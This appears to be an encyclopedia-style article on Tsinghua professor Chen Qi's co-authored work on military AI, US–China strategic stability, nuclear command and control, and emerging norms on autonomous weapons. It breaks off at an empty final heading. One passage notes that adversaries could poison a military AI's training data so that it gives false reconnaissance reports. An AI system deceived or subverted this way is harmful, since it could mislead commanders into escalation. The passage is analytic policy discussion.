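# Chen Qi on artificial intelligence, international security and US–China dialogue

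## Chen Qi's career and his published work on AI

Chen Qi (陈琪) is a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He mainly studies relations between China and the United States, international organisations and global governance. He is also a deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. With colleagues, he has written about how military AI (AI used in weapons, intelligence, planning or command) might unsettle relations between armed states, and how international rules for it might form. This work consists of only two journal articles and a CISS report that is probably an earlier version of the first article.

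### Education and posts

Chen earned his first degree in the Department of International Politics at Peking University (1987–1991) and a master's at Renmin University of China (1993–1996). He worked on his doctorate at Tsinghua University's Institute of International Studies from March 1998 to December 2002, and spent part of 2001 as a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was also a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois in 2005. These dates come from *Chen Qi*, his profile on the website of Tsinghua's School of Social Sciences.

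He is now a tenured professor in Tsinghua's Department of International Relations. Tsinghua University's staff list for the department, *教授* ("Professors"), gives research fields for twelve people. Two of his colleagues work in fields close to military AI. Wu Riqiang studies arms control, space security and strategic stability between China and the United States, and Li Bin studies international security and the role of science and technology in international relations. Chen's entry mentions neither weapons nor technology. He came to AI from the study of diplomacy and institutions, and he and his co-authors rely on other people's research for technical points.

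Until June 2020 Chen was also a resident scholar at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint centre of the university and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Chen Qi*, he ran the centre's US–China Track 2 dialogue, in which Chinese and American scholars discussed relations between their countries and East Asian affairs. In Track 2 talks, experts discuss policy without representing their governments; official talks are Track 1. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, use the term in the same sense for the separate talks between CISS and Brookings, which they helped to lead. Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and Allen is a retired American general.

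Chen was already a professor when Tsinghua set up CISS on 7 November 2018. CISS describes itself as a think tank whose aims include giving policy suggestions to decision-makers, so it writes for officials as well as scholars. Some of its fellows work elsewhere, including an editor at the magazine *World Affairs* and a research director at the Alibaba Research Institute. In its list of fellows, CISS names Da Wei as director and Chen as deputy director.

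Chen's other posts are harder to confirm for 2026, because the university's profiles of him are undated and three still list the Carnegie position six years after it ended. His professorship and deputy directorship of CISS are the best documented. He is also listed as director of Tsinghua's Center for China–US Relations, a member of the university's teaching committee and chairman of the academic committee of its institute for research on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Any of these appointments may have ended without the profiles being updated. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance also publishes a profile of him, Tsinghua University's *CHEN Qi*, but it lists no specific role for him at the institute.

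The profiles also disagree about his work for the United Nations. CISS's *CHEN Qi* lists him as a member of an expert group of the "National Security Committee of the United Nations". The other profiles name the UN Commission on Human Security, and the Carnegie Endowment's, the most specific, places him in the commission's expert group for partner countries from 2006 to 2008. "National Security Committee" looks like a mistranslation. The role ended about a decade before Chen published anything on AI.

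Chen is an editor of *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, published in English, and associate editor of its Chinese-language counterpart, the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*. He is also secretary-general of the Chinese Community of Political Science and International Studies, an academic association.

### Research before AI

Tsinghua University lists Chen's publications up to 2017, and none is about AI. The largest group is about states intervening in each other's affairs. Chen gave a paper on "reconstructing norms of intervention" at a conference in Singapore in December 2008. In 2009 he published two articles, one on the concept of intervention and its legitimacy and one on its normative side. His 2012 monograph is about intervention among the Chinese states of the Spring and Autumn period (roughly 770 to 476 BC), when many states competed under a weak royal house,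 and what modern China might learn from it.

In this literature, a norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Non-intervention is a familiar example. States profess it but sometimes break it, and when they do, they usually feel obliged to give a justification that others might accept.

From about 2015 Chen wrote more about institutions and who leads them. He published articles on leadership in the design of international institutions (2015), the flow of rules in international economic governance (2016), and leadership and change in the international economic system (2017). In November 2015 he also published a piece on UN reform and the governance of global security in *Democracy Today*, a Myanmar periodical. His work on armed forces includes an article on the naval options of rising powers and a working paper on China's first appearance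 at RIMPAC, the large naval exercise that the United States hosts in the Pacific. Technology appears only in two studies commissioned by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, one comparing how Chinese and American research institutions for innovation operate and the other on innovation strategy in the Nordic countries.

Two of these older questions return in the writing on AI: what makes states accept a limit on their own conduct, and how far the powerful decide what that limit will be. *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the longer of the two articles that bear Chen's name, leaves for future research how different actors gain and use power over the rules for AI, and how "power politics" and "moral politics" play out between them. Chen's years of work on the legitimacy of intervention might explain this framing,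 but so might the background of the first author, Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生), a postdoctoral researcher at CISS whose field is AI and international security. The paper's grant, from China's National Social Science Fund, was also for research on the security challenges of AI and the evolution of norms. The overlap with Chen's earlier work is therefore weak evidence that he supplied the question.

### The writings on AI

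Chinese research on AI surged in 2017, according to *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), an annotated bibliography by Su and Yuan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese political scientists at first wrote mostly about what other countries were doing with AI, and later about what it would mean for relations between the great powers.

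Chen's contribution belongs to that later phase and begins with a CISS report whose English title is "Uncertainties: Why Are We Concerned about the Impact of AI on International Security?" CISS lists it as Issue 8 of its *Research Reports*, dated 21 February 2020, and names no author. Su and Yuan attribute it to Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, in that order, and date it to 2019. The 2020 date may be when CISS put the English notice online. The report opens with the observation that scientists generally consider AI to be still "weak", able only to carry out a certain task or deal with a specific issue.

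In 2020 Chen and Zhu, again with Chen as first author, published "为何担心人工智能冲击国际安全" ("Why worry that AI will shake international security") in *People's Tribune* (人民论坛), a magazine of the *People's Daily* group, in issue 8, pages 124–127. Its Chinese title is the report's title without the first word, "uncertainty", which is the main reason to think the two are versions of one text. At four pages, it is closer to an essay than a research article. In it, Chen and Zhu discuss how AI could raise the risk of conflict between states.

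The 2023 article, "人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理", appeared in the March issue of *Forum on Science and Technology in China* (中国科技论坛), starting on page 160. Its four authors are, in order, Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen of the City University of Macau, Chen Qi, and Chen Jin (陈劲) of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management. The two Chens are easy to confuse in short citations. The journal received the manuscript on 29 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the authors updated it until at least August. They therefore have in mind military AI used for drones, targeting and the analysis of images and intelligence, much as in 2020.

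CISS has continued to publish reports on AI. In March 2026, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote about the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*. In June, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the development, use and governance of AI in China and the United States in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Chen wrote none of the eleven signed chapters in these two reports, so the opinions in them on large language models or artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of work) cannot be taken as his. The same is true of technical papers by the various computer scientists who publish as "Qi Chen" or "Chen Qi". The safest way to recognise him is by the characters 陈琪 together with an affiliation to CISS or to Tsinghua's international relations department.

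It is also hard to attribute views within the 2023 article, because most of it is a survey. Zhu and colleagues say they aim to sort existing views and the assumptions behind them, not to offer a theoretical framework for how norms arise. They describe four positions on how AI will affect international security. Some analysts expect it to set off arms races, some expect it to make crises more dangerous, and some worry most about Chinese and American rivalry for technological leadership. A fourth group thinks the danger is overrated because armed forces are slow to adopt systems they do not trust. This last position contradicts the other three, so it would not make sense to attribute all four to Zhu and colleagues.

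In the Chinese text, phrases such as 有观点认为 ("there is a view that") and 有研究认为 ("some research holds that") often mark a claim as someone else's. For example, Zhu and colleagues report the claim that AI could help an enemy track and destroy the missiles a state keeps for retaliation. They take it from a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so quoting it as Chen Qi's opinion would misattribute it. Soon afterwards, they give the reply of experts who think AI could just as well make deterrence more stable.

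Chen and his three co-authors state their own views less often. They use the phrase 本文认为 ("this article holds") to introduce their main thesis, that no single approach to governing military AI will dominate in the short term. They also find American assurances about AI and nuclear weapons unconvincing, and near the end they suggest that China and the United States might both agree not to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Chen signed these conclusions as the third of four authors. The journal printed no account of who wrote which parts, and its biographical note covers only Zhu.

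Zhu and colleagues cite the 2020 *People's Tribune* article for one claim, that a state afraid of losing its retaliatory force might attack the enemy's sensors or resort to deception. Chen was the first of that article's two authors, so it is a better guide to his own thinking than their paper, though it is just as hard to tell how much of it is Zhu's.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Chen and his co-authors discuss AI largely in terms that scholars developed for nuclear weapons and arms races. In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, which leaves both less safe. For example, a government may build missile defences only to protect its cities, but a rival that relies on its missiles for deterrence will probably build more because the defences make its existing ones less effective.

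*Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little reason to strike first or to race for more arms. *Crisis stability* is the part of it that concerns pressure to strike first during a crisis. It depends heavily on a *second strike*, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. As long as both sides are sure they can retaliate, neither gains by striking first. A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a motive to use them early, even if it never wanted a war.

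States protect their second strike by hardening their launch sites, concealing their weapons and having more of them than they strictly need. This is pressing for China, whose nuclear arsenal Su and Yuan describe as relatively small, though growing rapidly. A country with fewer weapons has more to fear from any technology that makes hidden ones easier to find.

*Nuclear command and control* means the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. AI could help analysts sift warnings of an attack while people still make every decision, or it could take over part of the decision to launch. A promise to keep AI "out of" command and control can therefore be broad or narrow, depending on which of these uses a government has in mind.

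*Lethal autonomous weapons* select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. This is a working description, because governments have not agreed on a definition. In a July 2022 working paper, which Su and Yuan quote, China called some autonomous weapons "acceptable" even with a high degree of autonomy, provided they always remain under human control. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover these systems only if it defined autonomous weapons broadly.

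## How AI could make conflict between major powers more likely

Most of the dangers that Zhu and colleagues discuss in the first half of their 2023 article come from governments reacting to one another's AI rather than from machines acting on their own. The article begins with research by the Dutch peace organisation PAX on six countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Israel and South Korea. All six were spending more on military AI and were determined not to fall behind.

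### Arms races

Zhu and colleagues expect a race in AI to be about quality, because a state that leads in information technology can get more out of the forces it already has. In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build more warheads.

Such a lead is hard to measure because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the quality of a targeting program. AI is also dual-use, meaning that civilian and military systems share many methods. An army can use openly available technology to train a military system, and its rivals will not know how much it has gained. Zhu and colleagues think this uncertainty magnifies a government's fear for its survival. Dual-use technology also spreads easily, so a state may spend heavily on an advantage that soon disappears.

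Fear can also lead states to field weapons that do not work properly. Many AI systems are easy to attack or fail in conditions they were not trained for. These weaknesses ought to make governments cautious and slow the race. But a government that thinks it is losing may relax its safety rules and accept substandard or untested weapons. Zhu and colleagues take this last point from the American analyst Paul Scharre.

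Zhu and colleagues' main example from a real war is the fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which began on 27 September 2020. Azerbaijan turned to drones when its ground attack stalled. It used TB-2s, which can both find and strike targets, Harop "suicide" drones, three types of reconnaissance drone and converted An-2 aircraft, and it gained the upper hand. Zhu and colleagues cite the view that this success will persuade more countries to buy armed drones. The example is fairly weak evidence about AI, because they do not identify anything that AI did in the fighting, and neither side had nuclear weapons.

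Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on US–China strategic stability"), argue that American advances are forcing China to respond. They point to China's DF-41 and DF-17 missiles, which are mobile or hard to intercept, and to its progress in anti-submarine warfare, drones, electronic warfare and lasers. They recommend that China greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces. They regard this as defensive, but American planners would probably see it as a reason to speed up their own military AI development, which makes the paper a good example of the security dilemma as well as an analysis of it.

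It is harder to say how much of the present arms build-up AI has caused. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) identifies Golden Dome, the American missile defence project, as a possible cause of a new arms race. All of these pressures would exist without AI, and neither Ding and Jiang nor Zhu and colleagues separate AI's effect from the effects of these pressures.

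### Crises and nuclear retaliation

AI could also mislead leaders during a crisis. Zhu and colleagues mention that programmers can unintentionally build bias into a system through the rules and data they choose. An enemy can poison the training data so that the system gives false reconnaissance reports and leads its owner into a trap. If an AI system recommends a move that no human would have expected, the side that makes the move gains surprise, but the other side finds it harder to interpret, and the crisis may escalate. Leaders who believe that the system will always work may also show off their forces more boldly.

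Ding and Jiang explain in more detail why people might trust these systems too much. One reason is time, and they cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Another is habit, since people tend to accept a computer's output without checking it and to assume that an old system's safety checks still exist in the new one. Their example is Lavender, an AI system Israel used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they contributed almost nothing beyond their approval.

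Lavender shows that a human can be formally in charge of a decision yet have little influence on it. This doesn't mean a president would approve a nuclear launch in the same way, since launches are not routine and the stakes are far higher. But because nuclear crises are rare, an AI system meant to help with one would have very little data to learn from. Ding and Jiang think this makes errors more likely, especially where the same base or missile can serve both conventional and nuclear missions.

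The more serious worry is that better tracking could weaken a state's second strike and push it to fire first.

Better tracking can sharply reduce the number of missile launchers that survive an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, 10 survive. If better tracking raises that chance to 90%, only 2 survive on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the risk of losing all 20 grows even faster, from about one in a million to about 12%.

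Missile defence would make this worse. Ding and Jiang note that the US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to detecting, tracking and hitting targets. Better tracking and better interception reinforce each other, because a defence that could never stop 10 missiles might stop 2 if the others had been found and destroyed before launch.

In 2020, Chen and Zhu Rongsheng suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors. This would protect a state's missiles to some extent, but it would also make the state's behaviour less predictable. An attack on satellites or radars during a crisis could easily look like the start of a war.

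Some experts, according to Zhu and colleagues, think AI could make deterrence more stable. Nuclear powers that distrust each other often have to guess what the other side intends, and better intelligence would make this less of a guess. AI could also help inspectors monitor nuclear sites. A state whose silos have become easier to find could strengthen them. In the example above, suppose the attacker finds 90% of the launchers but half of those it finds withstand the attack. About 11 would then survive, slightly more than at the start of the example. Strengthening would not help mobile launchers and submarines much, because they rely on concealment.

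Zhu and colleagues present this as other people's view, but Chen had already expressed it in a CISS report with Zhu, which Saalman (2026) dates to August 2018. According to Saalman's summary in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Chen and Zhu made the same points about intelligence, silos and verification, and thought the instability was "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level. Chen therefore seems to have been less pessimistic about AI and nuclear weapons than the 2023 article alone suggests, although the report's title, a question about why people are worried, implies that he and Zhu covered the dangers too.

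The AI tools that states could use to reassure each other are largely the same ones they could use for targeting. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a program to find Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. Zhu and colleagues cite such a study to support the claim that AI could help with verification, while Ding and Jiang cite the Missouri work as an example of what AI can do for American military intelligence.

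Other Chinese scholars disagree that AI threatens nuclear stability. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), argued that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional forces without affecting stability based on nuclear deterrence, and expected it to help preserve the balance between those powers. Their conclusion holds only if AI does not make hidden missiles much easier to find, and Ding and Jiang fear that it will.

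By 2026 experts were also discussing the danger that an AI system could cause an incident neither government had ordered, which the 2023 article's section on crises does not mention. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

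### The technology contest between China and the United States

Zhu and colleagues also report the view that China and the United States are already in a security dilemma over AI. The United States treats China's progress as a threat and tries to restrict it, and China concludes that it must move faster to overcome the restrictions. Zhu and colleagues add that misperception makes the United States more suspicious of China's intentions, but they do not ask whether China might misread the United States in the same way.

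Some policy analysts think the contest becomes more dangerous when governments present it as one between political systems. Zhu and colleagues cite a July 2021 meeting at which senior Biden administration officials, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken, called for the United States to keep its technological lead. They also wanted to work with allies to defend "democratic values" and to lead in setting the rules. Zhu and colleagues warn that such zero-sum thinking could divide the world into hostile camps, and quote a 2019 warning from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, about two competing worlds, each with its own currency, internet and AI.

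Other scholars counter that the two countries depend on each other too much to separate safely. One study of science and engineering publications found that American output would fall sharply if the United States cut off research cooperation with China. China would lose as well. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has called zero-sum competition self-destructive for the same reason.

This reply is weak because it shows only that separation would cause losses. Governments often accept large losses for security, and joint papers in science and engineering have little direct bearing on military AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's instruction to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

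In November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Later that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his argument that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He based this argument on security rather than democratic values, so the security dilemma can apparently continue without the ideological language that worried analysts in 2021.

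### Reasons to think the danger is overestimated

AI can change the balance between armed forces only if they use it, and some researchers doubt they will adopt it quickly. Commanders and operators need training before they can rely on a new system. Different parts of an army adopt technology at different speeds, which can temporarily make it harder for them to work together. A system that misidentifies targets could cause heavy losses. Members of Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, found that the military resisted a change that would not bring immediate benefits.

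Formal approval is also slow, according to figures that Zhu and colleagues take from a 2019 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Submitting an application takes two weeks. The applicant then needs six months to share the necessary data and get the organisation's permission, and another six months to a year to persuade other departments to let the system run on their platforms. Software updates take several more months, so the whole process lasts well over a year and perhaps close to two.

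These figures describe the United States in peacetime, and Zhu and colleagues link the delays to a peacetime mindset. Lonergan points to the recent use of AI tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Saalman's survey of published sources also finds signs of AI across American and Chinese nuclear and nuclear-related systems, although much of this information comes from industry, technical journals and the press. Slow approval has evidently delayed military AI without stopping it. It also offers little protection once a system is in use, because operators can come to trust a program within days even if it took two years to approve.

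In their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics, saying that unreliable technology, cautious military cultures and long reviews weaken the claim that AI will upset strategic stability. But they mainly argue that nobody can settle the question yet, because most participants in the debate rely on theories of security and have done little empirical research. They call for more such research as military use of AI spreads.

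Much of the newer work has the same limitation. Ding and Jiang describe many real American systems, but rely on theoretical reasoning to argue that these systems raise the risk of war. Saalman comes closer to what the 2023 authors wanted by recording which functions of which weapons use AI. This is evidence of adoption, not of how leaders with these weapons would behave in a crisis.

The theories may also be a poor fit. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), identify two common mistakes. One is to treat AI as another nuclear weapon because both are disruptive, although they have different properties and affect security differently. The other is to treat China and the United States as a new version of the Cold War rivals and overlook everyone else. Zhu and colleagues partly anticipated the first criticism when they observed that nuclear weapons showed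 their destructive power immediately, while AI has to be combined with missiles, robots or cyber tools before it can transform warfare.

### Nuclear command and control

The 2023 article takes a clearer position on nuclear command and control. It considers two American assurances from 2019. That September, General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In November, an advisory board recommended strict testing before the Pentagon combined AI with nuclear or other high-risk weapons.

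Zhu and colleagues do not find these assurances very credible, because they leave out the aircraft that could deliver nuclear weapons. They say the US Air Force had already put AI into the F-35 fighter and the B-2 bomber to improve targeting and coordination with drones that fly alongside. A human might still order the attack while AI influenced how the aircraft found and hit its target. They argue that the United States should give more attention to human control and to showing that its systems are safe, instead of upgrading faster.

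"Already" may have been premature, since their source was a December 2019 magazine article whose title said AI "is going to make" the two aircraft stronger. The objection has since become more persuasive. Saalman lists AI-related work on the F-35 and the B-52H bomber, and points out that the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force. It is unclear which standard would apply to an aircraft that can carry both kinds of weapon. But Saalman also lists China's DF-26 missile and H-6N bomber among the systems thought to use AI, and finds China much less open than the United States about such work. If American promises are weak because they don't cover aircraft and missiles, Chinese promises are weak for the same reason.

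Zhu and colleagues proposed talks on AI and a joint promise not to hand nuclear command and control to it, but they doubted that the two governments could trust each other while relations were getting worse.

On 16 November 2024, twenty months after the article appeared, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in Lima. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the final decision but does not mention early-warning systems or software that would suggest a response. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the US made a broader promise to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision.

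In Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan says neither country was about to give AI control of its weapons when the statement was made, and calls the principle "a good place to start". The statement was still a step for China, which two months earlier had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with similar language at a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement resembles the 2023 proposal, but this does not show that the article influenced it. Shanahan had already made a similar promise for the United States alone in 2019.

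Since then the two governments have used broader but vaguer language. Saalman notes that in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to an older phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear ones. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

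As worded, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" could mean many things, and "involved" could describe even the role of Lavender's operators. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no timetable or plans for arms-control talks.

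The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards. These could include a minimum time for a leader to consider a warning, or a requirement to confirm it with a source that does not use AI. Each government could adopt such rules, but proving to the other that it was following them would be much harder because, as Ding and Jiang point out, military software can go unseen in ordinary computing facilities and change within weeks.

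## How international rules for military AI take shape

New international norms usually follow a crisis. As Zhu and colleagues describe the pattern, a large, urgent problem alarms leaders and the public, and states accept a new rule after a fairly long time. Military AI has not yet done harm on a global scale, so anyone who wants rules for it has to persuade governments to give up possible advantages now because of dangers that are mostly in the future. The second half of the 2023 article sorts such attempts, mostly other people's proposals, into three routes led by the major powers, by campaigners and by the people who build the technology.

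### Restraint among major powers

Some researchers expect states to show restraint in military AI out of self-interest. The American analyst Greg Allen compared AI with biological weapons, which also draw on dual-use science. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and its nuclear arsenal could still deter a biological attack. Allen concluded that the country could likewise do without AI that might threaten its own territory. The comparison is weaker for AI that guides drones or identifies targets, because nuclear weapons cannot replace it.

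Other scholars want international agreements on military AI. The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to develop channels for talks, measures of restraint and common rules, and some experts infer that doing the same for AI will take as long. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer think the major powers should agree on some minimum limits sooner. They describe three options: a treaty limiting AI weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on the laws of war, and a deal among the main powers on one particular kind of weapon. States could pursue all three at once, with a weak but quickly agreed code in place while diplomats worked on a treaty.

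Another proposal is to allow defensive autonomous weapons and restrict offensive ones. Defensive weapons deter attacks by increasing the attacker's likely losses. Zhu and colleagues accept that no weapon is purely defensive or offensive, but report three possible tests: how far it reaches, how much ammunition it carries and how autonomous it is. Range is a poor test where enemies are close together, because even a drone that flies only 50 kilometres could reach well inside a small neighbour.

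Zhu and colleagues want the leading AI powers to agree on limits soon, while they still can. But they also warn that making the technology safer could speed up the arms race, because leaders who trust their autonomous weapons will be more willing to use them.

So far China and the United States have chosen the loosest kind of restraint, political promises such as the Biden–Xi statement of 2024. In May 2026 their leaders also agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS. Zhu and colleagues had recommended such a dialogue three years earlier.

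### The trouble with the nuclear analogy

Su and Jia doubt that nuclear arms control is a good model for military AI rules. A bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium and large facilities, which outsiders can monitor. AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, and developers share much of their work openly. Nuclear regulators also know what the danger is, even if they don't know who has the material. Su and Jia argue that no one can predict what risks AI will bring or where they will appear.

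They think comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also do harm. Governments may conclude that they have to win a race. Developing countries may remember the limits that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty put on latecomers and hurry to build what they can before similar rules are imposed on AI.

Chen's work appears on both sides of this argument. Su and Jia cite the 2023 article as an example of the belief that China and the United States can learn from Soviet–American cooperation. On the page they cite, however, Zhu and colleagues are reporting other scholars' views. Su and Jia also quote with approval Chen and Zhu Rongsheng's statement, in an earlier CISS report, that in international security "uncertainty is the norm" and certainty is scarce.

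The criticism applies most to a treaty that would limit AI weapons by number or type, since inspectors would have little to count. It applies less to a promise about conduct, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, or to regular talks between rivals. Su and Jia's advice is also hard to act on. They recommend controlling the components through which AI spreads rather than the finished systems, yet they regard American restrictions on chips, model weights and cloud services as futile.

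### A ban on autonomous weapons

On 19 October 2012, seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its members had helped bring about treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they hoped to succeed again the same way, by using the media to make the legal and moral case to the public. By the time of the 2023 article, the campaign had 151 member organisations in 63 countries.

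The main forum for international rules on military AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2016, two UN human rights experts, Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that what worked for landmines will work for autonomous weapons. Governments were still arguing about what counts as an autonomous weapon, whereas the meaning of "landmine" is clear. Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies than mines, so states have more to lose by giving them up. Campaigners against mines had casualty figures and photographs of the maimed, while nobody had clear evidence that autonomous weapons had caused a humanitarian disaster.

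Public opinion is less of an obstacle than this might suggest. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global governance of AI security"), Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) cite a 2021 Ipsos poll in 28 countries, in which about 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21.5% supported them. Opposition was 55% in the United States and 42% in China. But a government can easily ignore public opinion when people don't consider the issue urgent.

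In their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues themselves argue against a total ban. They say that without an accepted definition, campaigners cannot tell governments which technologies to stop developing, and that a hasty ban would also hold back civilian AI and the economic growth that comes with it. They give no evidence for the second claim, which depends on how the ban is written. States outlawed chemical weapons without closing their chemical industries, and a treaty could similarly forbid certain uses of AI in war without banning the underlying software.

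Definition has since become a smaller problem. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But when the CCW's members met in Geneva that November, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. At around two o'clock on the last night, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which may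 or may not be binding. Løvold writes for an advocacy group's newsletter and blames the United States as well as Russia, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the same account of the result.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, includes China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China was therefore not the main obstacle. The United States was reluctant to be bound, and Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. China may have risked little by being open to a protocol, since Russia was already objecting, and a protocol would not have to ban the autonomous weapons that China considers acceptable.

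Zhu and colleagues were therefore right that a ban would be difficult, but they seem to have put too much weight on the definition, which mattered less than military interest. Russia's role also supports Su and Jia's warning against thinking only about the United States and China.

Campaigners could turn to the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a vote. There, 163 states have supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A treaty made outside the CCW would bind only the countries that joined it, and those with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

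### Engineers and companies

The people who build AI can refuse to put it into weapons. In January 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and a number of AI specialists signed an open letter asking researchers to make AI beneficial to people as well as more capable. Three years later, news broke that Google was helping with Project Maven, the American military's drone-video programme. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, announced that the company would not seek a new contract when the current one ended.

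Zhu and colleagues see this as a clear case of a shared belief in "AI for good" slowing the development of weapons. It shows that employees can change one company's decision, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop a programme, because a government can look for another supplier. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, argued that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies turned the Pentagon away. Zhu and colleagues expect nationalism and money to keep dividing engineers.

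The Pentagon depends on private companies for AI more than it did for earlier weapons. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI that an advisory board had recommended. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a compromise. In their view, the military has to justify its projects to the people whose help it needs, and each side gradually influences the other's idea of what is acceptable.

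The principles may also have made it easier to recruit companies without giving up any weapon. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point when they observe that states can publish principles and promise restraint to deflect moral criticism. There is little sign that the principles have slowed the use of AI in war. Bot Mutiny cites media reports that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Humans may approve each strike, so the weapons are not necessarily autonomous, but at that speed human approval could mean as little as it did for Lavender's operators.

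### Power, moral pressure and China's proposals

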